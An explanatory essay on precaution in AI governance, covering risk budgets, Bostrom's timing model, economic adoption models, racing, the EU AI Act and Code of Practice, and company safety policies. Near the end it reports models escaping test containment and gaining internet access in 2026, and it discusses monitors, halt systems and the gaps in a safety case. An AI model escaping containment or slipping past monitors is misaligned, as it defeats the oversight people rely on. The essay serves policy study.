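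Vredenburgh concludes that the precautionary principle may not require, or even permit, a ban on risky AI, because the answer depends on the scope at which the principle is applied, and the principle doesn't specify one. She expects politicians to consider one decision at a time, as they have with climate change. Expected-value reasoning largely avoids this problem because it has no threshold for action and counts every 0.1% of risk in full, but defenders of precaution need another remedy.

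### Budgets, checkpoints and policies

One remedy is a cumulative risk budget. If the total risk may not exceed 1%, companies can release ten of these models and must then stop, or they can make each model ten times safer and release all 100. This gives them a strong reason to reduce risk. But the budget requires numerical risk estimates, which nobody has according to the third premise, and somebody must divide it among rival companies. A trivial product released early could use up the allowance that a life-saving one needs later. The budget also needs a time limit, which brings back the original difficulty, because a fresh 1% every decade adds up to about 9.6% over a century.

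A deeper objection is that past risks are over. After ten harmless releases, the eleventh adds a 0.1% risk, just as the first did, and a company could fairly ask why it should be penalised for dangers that never materialised. The regulator's best answer is that she set the limit in advance because she knew every later release would look equally harmless on its own, just as someone might decide before a party to stop at two drinks because a third will seem harmless at the time.

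Fixed checkpoints depend less on numerical estimates. Regulators could hold a full review after every tenth model, or whenever models reach some level of ability, and use what they had learned to decide whether to continue. Even an arbitrary checkpoint deals with vagueness by setting a clear line, much as a speed limit does. But checkpoints can fail in the same way as a review of each release. If the regulator considers only the next ten models, she finds a 0.996% risk each time and approves all 100 in ten steps. To avoid this, she has to consider the risk from models beyond the next checkpoint as well.

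It is better to judge the whole policy than each release separately. A policy of releasing models like these until something goes wrong has a 9.5% chance of ending in disaster over 100 releases, well above a 1% trigger. Cappelen and colleagues defend a similar approach, arguing that a decision-maker should count how today's choice affects later ones. Each year of development embeds AI more deeply in society and makes it harder to stop. Suppose that one release makes it ten percentage points more likely that the other 99 will follow. Those 99 carry a combined risk of 9.4%, so the release adds about 0.94% by making them more likely, plus its own 0.1%. The total is 1.04%, enough for a single release to trigger the principle.

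A company can reply that its rivals would release the other models anyway, so its own decision changes nothing. That may be true of one company, which is a reason to put the question to governments that could jointly control the series. It also helps to limit how broadly a policy is defined, because nearly any activity looks dangerous on a large enough scale, and someone could group AI with all computing or with all technology since the steam engine. A reasonable limit is to assess the widest policy that the decision-makers could adopt and enforce, with all its benefits and risks. They could then revise it at checkpoints.

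Cappelen and colleagues agree with Vredenburgh about the politics but argue that the principle, applied ideally, would require a ban at some point, because the growing risk must eventually cross any threshold for applying it. That follows only if the risk keeps growing, and it doesn't establish whether the ban would be required next year or in 50 years.

### Sudden and accumulating catastrophe

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and Vredenburgh applies the distinction to precaution. A decisive catastrophe is sudden, like a nuclear war, and is caused by an agent or group that controls something immensely destructive. An accumulative catastrophe builds up as AI spreads through the economy, politics and the armed forces, weakening institutions that depend on one another until a shock makes them collapse together.

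Vredenburgh's example of accumulation is a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the early failures were small and didn't lead to stricter rules. Once reserves were low enough, one shock could spread through the whole system. Hospitals, power companies and courts could create a similar risk if they all came to rely on the same few AI models and dismissed the staff who could manage without them. Each might save money for years before one fault disabled them all.

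For a sudden catastrophe, the natural precautions are secure test environments, limits on the most capable models and, if those aren't enough, a halt. A halt on new models would do much less about risks that accumulate gradually, because organisations could keep adopting existing models. For these risks, Vredenburgh recommends monitoring the whole system and testing how well it withstands shocks, as central banks have done since the financial crisis. Regulators could also require essential services to keep a way of working without AI, though none of these measures would prevent a superhuman system from suddenly seizing power.

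The two dangers can overlap. Cappelen and colleagues describe AIs that slowly gain power and then destroy humanity all at once. They expect accidents to be the most promising route to a ban, because an accident can win public support that argument can't. Vredenburgh doubts that this would work for accumulating risks, because no accident is alarming enough while the system can still absorb the shocks. She adds that a regulator who kept safety rules loose in the hope of a useful accident would be treating its victims as mere means. Replying to other critics, Cappelen and colleagues say they propose only to use accidents, not to cause or allow them.

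The distinction also affects how to count past risks. If an early model could have caused only a sudden disaster and has since gone out of use, its danger is over, and counting its risk against a budget makes sense only as part of a plan made in advance. A model that hospitals and power companies still depend on adds to the fragility every day, so a regulator has to count it along with the next model, even if its release went smoothly.

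## What if delay is itself dangerous?

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from illness or old age. If advanced AI could cure the diseases that kill them, a year's delay might lead to millions of avoidable deaths. A pause on AI would then resemble the pesticide ban in Sunstein's paralysis argument, which prevents some cancers but lets malaria spread.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has developed this argument in the most detail. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. This surprised many readers, because his 2014 book *Superintelligence* had helped make AI catastrophe a serious subject. Bostrom compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to a dangerous operation for a fatal heart condition, rather than to Russian roulette, as people often do. The patient may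 die during the operation, but without it she will die of the disease. If she waits, she may find a better surgeon, or she may die first.

### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, since world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He supposes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Someone that healthy has about a 0.07% chance of dying in any year, and if that chance never rose, they could expect to live another 1,400 years.

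The simplest version of the model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. If a launch has probability *x* of killing everyone, it gives people an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years, which is more than the 40 they would have without it as long as *x* is below about 97%. Even at 95%, the average is 70 years. The limit depends heavily on how many years success would add to people's lives. If it added only 20, the limit would be 33%.

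The next version adds the option of waiting while researchers make the technology safer. Suppose their work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, so that a 50% risk falls to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. People meanwhile die of other causes at a constant 2.5% a year, the rate that gives an average of 40 more years. For this rate of progress, Bostrom's results are:

| Risk if launched today | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
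|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best delay | none | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years | 15.9 years |

The formula behind the table is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk today, *m*₀ is the present death rate (0.025), *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400, or about 0.0007), and *r* is the rate of safety progress. A fall of 10% a year corresponds to a continuous rate of 0.1054. For a starting risk of 50%:

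- 0.5 × (0.025 + 0.1054) = 0.0652
- 0.0652 / (0.025 − 0.0007) = 2.68
- ln(2.68) = 0.987
- 0.987 / 0.1054 = 9.4 years

If the second line comes to less than 1, the best delay is zero.

When the risk is 50%, another year of research removes about five percentage points of it. The person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, but this counts for only half as much because the launch might have killed them anyway, so waiting is worthwhile. When the risk is 10%, a year of research removes only one point, which is too little to justify the wait. The benefit and harm of waiting are equal at about 19%, so in this version of the model it is best to launch as soon as the chance of killing everyone has fallen to that level, wherever the risk starts.

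The assumed death rate makes this threshold higher than it should be. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.76% of the world's population, which is less than a third of Bostrom's 2.5%. His constant rate gives the right average lifespan, but it moves many deaths from the distant future to the next few years. With 0.76% in the formula, the threshold falls to about 6%, and the best delay from a starting risk of 50% grows from 9.4 years to 20. This overcorrects, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, so the right answer on Bostrom's other assumptions lies between the two.

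The rate of safety progress matters just as much, and nobody knows what it is. With a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is 3.9 years if research halves the risk every year, but zero if research removes only 1% of the risk each year, because waiting would reduce the risk too little.

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves steadily. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they can study the finished system, so he assumes that risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the following year, and more slowly after that. In one scenario, the system would normally take five years to build, and the risk starts at 50%. The best plan is to skip those five years if possible, then pause for 1.3 years before launching. On his figures, the risk at launch would still be about 26%. He sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In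 a further version, developers run safety tests during the pause, launching sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

This is still a form of precaution, since Bostrom recommends pausing at the point where he thinks we would learn the most from it. His position differs from Häggström's mainly in how much danger is tolerable when the pause ends and who gets to decide.

### Future people, doubtful benefits and consent

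Human extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, and Bostrom's model gives this no weight. The omission is striking because his earlier work did much to persuade people that future generations matter enormously. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* examines one moral perspective and leaves the other for future work. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom added that he doesn't consider the perspective correct on its own, but thinks it could be part of a more plausible view. One critic replied that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality.

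Counting future people changes the answer a great deal, because the main danger of waiting is then that something else, such as a nuclear war, destroys humanity before it can benefit from AI. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk from AI against these background dangers. Suppose they have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and research again removes 10% of the remaining AI risk annually. If the AI risk starts at 50%, it is best to wait about 38 years, until it is just under 1%. Individual deaths during the wait hardly affect this result, because those people's descendants can still benefit later.

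The benefits are also at least as uncertain as the harms, since no machine has yet cured ageing or wiped out humanity. Bostrom replies that 1,400 years is a conservative figure for a successful launch, and he gives results for smaller gains too. Uncertainty alone doesn't defeat his argument. If a launch that didn't kill everyone had only a 10% chance of delivering the 1,400 years and otherwise left lifespans unchanged, survivors would get 176 years on average. Launching would then still beat never launching if the risk of killing everyone was below 77%.

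But modest changes in how people value the future can reverse the results of Bostrom's model. If there is a 50% risk that research can't reduce, and every year of life counts equally, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately. If people value each year 3% less than the one before, the best choice is never to launch. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best choice is again to launch immediately. Bostrom reports all these results, and they show that the model can't settle whether or when to launch without a judgement about how much people should want a very long life.

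Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom substitutes his own answer to that question for other people's. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. Half the respondents in the Australian survey refused a 1% risk of catastrophe, which partly supports him, though they were offered only 20 extra years. Bostrom allows for people who value each additional year less than the last, which lengthens the delays somewhat. He also considers how much people care about their relatives, but concludes that this makes little difference, because the young care about their parents much as the old care about their grandchildren.

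Häggström's most serious objection is that the paper never mentions consent. A heart patient decides for herself whether to have surgery, while a launch would subject everyone to the risk at once. He asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, since requiring unanimous agreement would amount to a ban. Bostrom replies in the online discussion that people can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it, and that the real decision will probably come out of a process that is far from fully legitimate. His reply is a reason to do the calculation, but it doesn't entitle anyone to act on the result.

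Consent is also a problem for those who favour delay. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off should favour speed. A dying patient hasn't agreed to wait for a cure, just as a healthy 20-year-old hasn't agreed to risk her life for one. If Buchak's example of the broken seatbelts is a guide, only the 20-year-old's consent is needed. But that is harder to accept when delay lets people die than when, as in Buchak's example, it makes them late.

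### When waiting teaches something

Economists have a separate argument for delay that applies even to people who don't mind risk. Suppose a new technology would bring society a benefit of 10 a year if it is safe and a loss of 30 a year if it is harmful, and there is a 20% chance that it is harmful. Its expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 a year, or 4 over two years, so in a simple comparison, adopting it is better than never adopting it.

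Now suppose adoption is irreversible, but a year's research would reveal whether the technology is harmful. If society waits a year and adopts the technology only if it is safe, the expected value is 0.8 × 10, or 8. Waiting is twice as good as adopting now, because it preserves the choice until there is better evidence. An expected-value calculation can include this benefit only if waiting is one of the options.

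The result depends on whether people can reverse their decision and on where the knowledge comes from.

| | A year's research reveals any harm | Only a year's use reveals any harm |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption is reversible | Adopt now: 10; wait: 8 | Adopt now: 10; wait: 2 |
| Adoption is irreversible | Adopt now: 4; wait: 8 | Adopt now: 4; wait: 2 |

Waiting is better in only one of the four cases, where adoption is irreversible and research can succeed without adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study that case in a model of a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, the productivity of a new technology such as generative AI grows faster than that of the old one, but the new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some industries that adopted it can't switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's capabilities, and people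 learn about the danger simply as time passes without a disaster.

In one illustrative example, the initial chance of disaster is 20%, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. If nothing has gone wrong after 20 years, the chance that it ever will has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Half of the industries using the technology could not stop using it after a disaster, with losses of one to five times their output. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to start with the least dangerous industries and speed up as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

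In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly, both because it does more damage when it goes wrong and because its future benefits are so large that losing the first few years of them hardly matters. The model has a single representative household that lives for ever, so a late benefit is only slightly less valuable. Bostrom draws nearly the opposite conclusion from large benefits because his model has mortal people who may die before the benefits arrive. Someone who thinks AI will mainly raise incomes has more reason to use Acemoglu and Lensman's model, and someone who expects it to save the lives of people now living has more reason to use Bostrom's.

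The economists' model doesn't cover extinction properly, because it treats damage as lost output. It also assumes that people learn at the same speed however little they use the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans considers the opposite assumption, that only real use reveals the harms. In his model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so nobody learns anything by waiting.

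In Gans's model, with the numbers from the two-year example and irreversible adoption, a planner should introduce the technology in two-thirds of the economy in the first year. This is worth about 4.7, compared with 4 for adopting it everywhere. If the chance of harm is 26% instead of 20%, the simple sum is negative, which would rule out adoption. But the planner should still introduce the technology in nearly half the economy, because what she learns is worth more than the expected loss. Learning by doing therefore makes planners more careful if they are optimistic about the technology and bolder if they are pessimistic. When adoption is reversible, learning by doing generally favours moving faster.

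Gans gives schools as an example of harms that a laboratory would miss. Generative AI may discourage students by making assessment harder, but over time it may also help them learn in new ways, and only experience in real schools would show the overall effect. But other dangers appear before release, as the escapes of 2026 did. The case for learning by doing is much weaker for a sudden catastrophe, because people might not survive to learn from it.

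The British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody knows yet which changes it needs. By the time the harms are clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Under a strong precautionary rule, regulators act early and accept that some restrictions will prove unnecessary. Collingridge preferred trial and error, in which people introduce technologies in small steps, keep them flexible and avoid designs that would be hard to undo.

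Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, turn a similar idea into a formal rule. In their model, people learn both by waiting and by using a technology, and they can't undo its spread. The regulator caps how fast a company may scale up in each period and revises the cap as evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives the regulator a better guaranteed result when she doesn't know what the company knows or how far its interests differ from society's. The rule uses maximin only to guard against the worst possible company, and weighs the technology itself by expected value. In the model, society loses nothing if a company goes slower than the cap, because the company has usually seen a reason for caution. The proof assumes that the regulator can observe the technology's spread and enforce the limit, which is much harder when several countries are competing.

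### If only one side stops

Even a well-timed pause may backfire if only one developer observes it. Suppose a careful company would launch a system with a 10% chance of catastrophe, a careless rival would launch one with a 20% chance, and only the first launch matters. If the careful company withdraws and the rival carries on, the danger doubles. Withdrawing reduces the danger only if the rival is more likely than not to stop too.

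The argument is weaker if racing leads the careful company to take more risks. If it has to skip so many tests to stay ahead that its own risk rises to 18%, withdrawing helps as long as the rival has more than a one in ten chance of withdrawing too. Companies also have a motive to overlook this, since each can think of itself as the careful one. If all of them reason this way, they all race, and each can justify it by pointing to a worse rival.

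Better safety techniques don't automatically solve the problem. Binder notes that it is rational for selfish people who value their own survival to accept bigger gambles with AI than humanity as a whole should. A technique that cuts a launch's risk from 60% to 30% may therefore lead someone to go ahead who would otherwise have held back.

Bostrom sees the most promise in a pause by a developer that is already ahead. Such a developer can use its lead for extra safety work without letting anyone overtake it, and the pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. On his assumptions about how quickly safety improves once the system exists, a lead of three and a half months would cut the risk by about 30%, from 20% to 14%. This gives companies a reason to save their delays for the last stage before release, but it offers little beyond that because leads are short. Bostrom estimates that the current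 lead is a few months at most and says it is unclear who holds it.

A government can impose a longer pause, but only on the companies it controls. Research may move to less careful countries or, if the rules exempt national security, into secret military projects. An international agreement could prevent both if countries could check that others were complying. Bostrom fears that such an agreement might become permanent, or require surveillance so intrusive that it leads to tyranny. He also warns that if chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI could make a sudden and dangerous leap when the pause ends.

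All these dangers are plausible, but he lists them without saying how likely they are. A critic who demands good evidence before acting on fears about AI should also demand it for fears about a pause. Several of the dangers also depend on how the pause is designed. A treaty that covers the production of the most advanced chips would do more to prevent a sudden leap than one that covers only large training runs. An expiry date would make a permanent pause less likely, though governments could still renew the treaty.

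A rule requiring people to prevent any plausible increase in the risk of catastrophe might forbid a careful developer to race, but it might also forbid that developer to let a reckless one take the lead. In that case, under Steel's consistency test, the rule can't justify stopping alone, but it can justify a joint halt that gives nobody the lead and creates no comparable danger. For a single company, it supports more modest measures, such as using up its lead on tests and promising to stop if its main rivals do. Bostrom describes a limited version for governments, in which the United States and China, at roughly the same stage of AI development, suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that the biggest data centres are idle.

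### Principles for innovation

Some critics want to replace the precautionary principle. Max More, a philosopher who favours using technology to extend human abilities, proposed the proactionary principle, which treats people's freedom to innovate as highly valuable, even critical, to humanity. Under this principle, anyone considering a restriction should judge risks by the available science rather than by popular opinion, and count the opportunities it would destroy as well as its direct costs. Measures should be proportionate to the size and probability of the harm. More observes that the importance of the most useful technologies was seldom obvious or well understood when people invented them.

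A supporter of the European Commission's guidelines would accept much of this, since they also require proportionality and an examination of costs and benefits. The main difference is that More places the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction. His version of proportionality also depends on the probability of harm, so it gives little help when nobody can estimate that probability. And the history of useful inventions leaves out technologies that proved harmful, such as asbestos, whose uses and dangers were both poorly understood in its early years.

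Large European companies proposed a milder idea, the innovation principle, in 2013, asking lawmakers to consider the effect on innovation whenever they plan precautionary rules. This version is compatible with the Rio wording of the precautionary principle, which calls only for cost-effective measures, because a government can count lost innovation among the costs. The strong forms of the two principles do conflict, since a strong innovation principle would allow a technology until somebody proved it harmful.

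*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, by the economist Kim Kaivanto, uses decision theory to reconcile the weak forms of the two principles and applies the result to AI. The framework provides a formal basis for regulatory sandboxes and for their limits. In a sandbox, a company tries out a new product under a regulator's supervision, usually with a small number of users and for a limited time. This appeals to both sides because the company gets to use its product, the regulator limits the possible damage, and both get evidence that they couldn't get as safely from a ban or an unrestricted release.

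Suppose, in the two-year example, that adoption is irreversible and only use can reveal the harm, but a sandbox trial in a tenth of the economy reveals it as reliably as full adoption would. The trial year is worth 0.2. In the second year, there is an 80% chance of adopting a safe technology everywhere, which adds 8 to the expected value, and a 20% chance of being stuck with a harmful one in a tenth of the economy, which subtracts 0.6. The total is 7.6, nearly as good as the 8 that society would get if research alone could reveal the harm.

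Most of this advantage disappears if a small trial is less informative. Under Gans's assumption, a trial in a tenth of the economy has only a 10% chance of exposing a harmful technology, and the total falls to about 2.7, which is worse than adopting it everywhere at once. This is likely to be a problem for the accumulating dangers Vredenburgh describes, because a regulator can learn little from one hospital that relies on an AI model about what happens when every hospital relies on the same one.

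Acemoglu and Lensman use the word "sandbox" for a slightly different policy, in which low-risk industries may adopt the technology freely while the most dangerous ones must wait until a set date. In their model, some policy of this kind is always better than no regulation, provided companies don't bear the full cost of the damage they cause. It can allow AI to be used in translation, for example, long before it is used in power stations. Neither kind of sandbox is much use against a system that can break out of it, as OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in 2026.

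## What has precaution meant in AI law and company practice?

A regulatory sandbox still needs rules about which products must go through it, who supplies the evidence, and what happens if the evidence is poor. The AI rules that governments and companies have adopted so far differ on the same points, namely what triggers them, who bears the burden of proof, and what action follows. A rule can be precautionary in one of these respects but not in the others.

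### A law graded by risk

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for legislators from the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, describes the Act's four risk categories for AI systems: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The Act bans systems that pose an unacceptable risk. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education and policing. Once the rules for them take effect, providers must assess a system before selling it, arrange for human oversight, monitor it in use and report serious incidents.

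*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, traces this approach to the precautionary principle, which has been part of the EU's treaties since 1992. It compares the principle to American drug approval, where the manufacturer must show that a medicine is acceptably safe. The comparison fits high-risk AI on the burden of proof, but less well on what triggers the rules.

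The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, so legislators had to judge how dangerous each use was before they could put it in a category. For hiring, they had evidence. Amazon gave up on an automated recruitment system in 2015 after finding that it excluded women, because it had learned from ten years of applications that came mostly from men. A rule against this kind of discrimination is prevention rather than precaution, because people have already seen the harm.

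Suppose a company sells an AI that helps couples settle arguments, and nobody has studied what it does to their marriages. Without evidence of danger, the product is unlikely to be on the high-risk list, so the company has few duties or none. Under a strong precautionary rule, a use that nobody had studied would start in a strict category and move down as evidence of safety came in.

The Act is closer to precaution in its rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that these rules depend on what a model can do rather than its intended use. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, even if nobody has evidence that the model is dangerous.

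| | Trigger | Burden of proof | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable uses | The use is on a list of prohibited practices | Legislators have already decided | Ban |
| High-risk uses | The use is on a list of sensitive areas | The provider shows that it meets the requirements before sale | Sale with oversight and monitoring |
| Most capable general-purpose models | High capability, presumed above 10^25 calculations | The provider assesses the risks and reduces them | Safeguards, testing and incident reports |

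Computing power is easy to measure but is only a rough indicator of danger. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety guidance for these models assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. They warned in 2025 that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years, many of them well behind the most advanced. Unless the Commission raised the threshold, most of the models above it would be false alarms.

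### The principle by name

The precautionary principle appears by name in that guidance, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the Act. Those that sign the Code can rely on it to do so, as the Commission explains, and others have to find their own way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

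In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories recognise the "important role of the Precautionary Principle", particularly where missing or poor data prevent a complete assessment. The only consequence the text draws is that companies should consider where research and adoption are heading when they list a model's risks. If today's models can't design a dangerous virus but are improving quickly at the necessary steps, a company should list that risk now. This mild rule about evidence affects which dangers a company examines but leaves open what it must do about them.

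Other parts of the chapter are much stronger, though they don't mention the principle. A company must define measurable tiers of capability for each main risk, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary restrict, withhold or recall it.

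The company must also leave a safety margin to allow for the limits of its tests. Suppose it considers a model too dangerous to release if it can complete half the steps of some cyberattack. The model completes 40% of them in testing, but earlier tests of this kind have underestimated models by up to 15 percentage points. With a margin of 15 points, the company must treat the result as 55% and hold the model back. Toxicologists do much the same when they divide the dose that animals tolerate by 100.

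The burden of proof falls on the developer. Before release, it must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies its conclusion in detail and states the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. But the Code lets the developer write its own criteria for acceptable risk, provided it can justify them, and release the model without waiting for the Office's approval. The result depends heavily on where those criteria set the limit, as it does in Steel's version of the principle. The developer also assesses the risks of one model at a time, which leaves the scope problem unsolved.

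### Pace and reversibility

On 16 November 2026 the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors and its ethics advisers issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They argue that traditional guard rails are no longer enough. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) lists four recommendations: keep the existing rules strong, develop and deploy AI more slowly where the danger is greater, expand the independent evaluation of models, and set up a way to learn from failures.

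The advice on pace goes beyond the Act's four categories by considering how hard a use of AI is to reverse. Lower-risk applications may move faster, while those that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse need stronger testing, oversight and safeguards. Reversibility matters separately from risk. A town that uses AI to draft its letters can quickly return the work to clerks. If it uses the same model to run its water supply and lays off the engineers, undoing the decision may take years, even if a failure is no more likely. The economists' models of delay support this advice where research can reveal the harm in advance.

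The statement is non-binding advice. Its abstract also makes safety and security "absolute prerequisites" for AI while calling for a proportionate approach. These are hard to combine, because proportionality means considering the cost of a precaution, which an absolute requirement rules out. The advisers may mean that every system must reach a minimum level of safety and that costs count only above that level, but someone would then have to set the minimum.

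### Do states already have a duty to act?

European law binds only those who do business in Europe. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that every state already has a duty under international law to regulate AI:

1. AI might cause human extinction. Experts disagree about the probability, but generally accept that it isn't zero.
2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and it now extends to any threat to humanity's existence, including threats that have nothing to do with the environment.
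3. Human rights law requires states to protect the right to life.
4. States must therefore act to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, without waiting for proof.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Courts don't usually expect a state to protect people from every conceivable danger. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, often asks whether the authorities knew or should have known of a "real and immediate" risk to someone's life. The risk of extinction from a machine that nobody has built yet would be hard to fit into that test. If the precautionary principle binds states, it lowers the amount of evidence needed, so the right to life can also cover uncertain threats.

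It is doubtful that the precautionary principle binds them. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact legal scope. In the dispute over hormones in beef, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body declined in 1998 to decide whether the principle had become part of general international law. In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, but it was discussing seabed mining. No court has extended that trend to AI.

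In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). States that ask for new rules may not believe they are already under a duty, but governments also write treaties to spell out duties they accept.

Even if the duty exists, it falls on governments and doesn't by itself require developers to prove their models safe. The argument for requiring this is that developers know the most about their models and may not look hard for dangers unless they have to. But a government could also meet the duty by testing models itself, limiting computing power or strengthening its defences. The Rio wording doesn't mention the burden of proof, so a state that paid for a good testing laboratory could plausibly claim to have met the duty.

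Druzin and colleagues also complain that existing laws cover issues such as privacy and consumer safety but not extinction. The Code of Practice partly fills this gap by requiring signatories to assess the risk of losing control of a model.

### Thresholds and safety cases

The AI companies had similar policies before the Code existed, and its drafters borrowed from them. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes how they work. A company defines capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which it presumes a model is too dangerous to develop or release without extra protection. If a model reaches a threshold, the company adds the protection or, if that isn't enough, stops developing or releasing it. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to adopt such policies.

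A capability threshold suits precaution because the company can act without waiting for an accident or estimating the probability of one. But much depends on how clearly the company defines the threshold. Pistillo cites critics who complained that OpenAI's policy used an ambiguous phrase, "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons of mass destruction, and that Anthropic had not finished defining its highest thresholds. The British government had usefully suggested that different observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold.

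Pistillo, of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, recommends basing thresholds on precursory capabilities, the simpler skills that a dangerous ability is built from. A model will probably learn to find software flaws before it can run a whole cyberattack, so testing for the simpler skill gives earlier warning. He wants standards bodies to draw up a single list for all companies to use, which would make the companies' policies easier to compare.

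He also recommends safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear operators and companies in other industries where failures can kill people already write them. A threshold requires an AI company to act if tests show that a model is dangerous, while a safety case requires it to show that the model is safe enough before continuing, so a lack of evidence is a reason to stop. This is closer to a reversed burden of proof than anything else in company practice.

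### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, gave two reasons for slowing down: the attack on Hugging Face, and preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's own safety policy. OpenAI paused some of its training, as ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported. This was a precautionary use of a threshold, because the company acted when it thought the model might have crossed it.

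OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During the pause, the company wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, the documents would amount to full safety cases, a goal OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It admitted that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

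OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out the rules that followed. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. Frontier training runs have no live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

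A simple safety case for a training run could use these measures as follows:

- **Claim:** the run won't cause serious harm outside the laboratory.
- **The model can't get out.** There is no live connection, and strong models have tried to break the containment without success.
- **Staff would notice if it did.** Monitors have caught test models that misbehaved on purpose.
- **Staff could stop it in time.** The halt system works within 35 seconds.

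Setting the argument out like this makes it easier to attack. The failed attempts to break out show only that those models couldn't do it, and the model in training may be more capable. OpenAI's models escaped in July through a flaw that nobody had known about. The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order to halt, so a fast halt is little use if the monitors take a day to notice a problem. A reviewer could ask for evidence on each of these points and refuse permission until she got it.

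### Can a company judge its own evidence?

At OpenAI, the reviewer works for the company, which is similar to letting learner drivers mark their own tests. Learners bear the burden of proof because an examiner can fail them. If they marked their own tests, most would probably try to be honest, but the results wouldn't prove to the public that they could drive.

Self-assessment still has some advantages. OpenAI knows its systems better than any outsider, and it was able to pause a training run in September faster than a regulator could have reviewed the case. The pause also put the company at a competitive disadvantage, which is some evidence that it took its own rules seriously. Outsiders may not be ready to assess the models, either. The Code's lead drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and more than a year later the Commission's advisers were still asking for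 more independent capacity to evaluate models.

But outsiders can't check whether OpenAI resumed work on 1 October because the danger was under control or because waiting longer would have hurt the company. Kierans and colleagues argue that secrecy about testing and governance makes companies' safety claims difficult or impossible to verify. They cite research that found Japan's nuclear industry, before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, followed formally correct procedures but routinely engaged in "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. People who want a project to continue could easily overlook such knowledge when they write its safety case.

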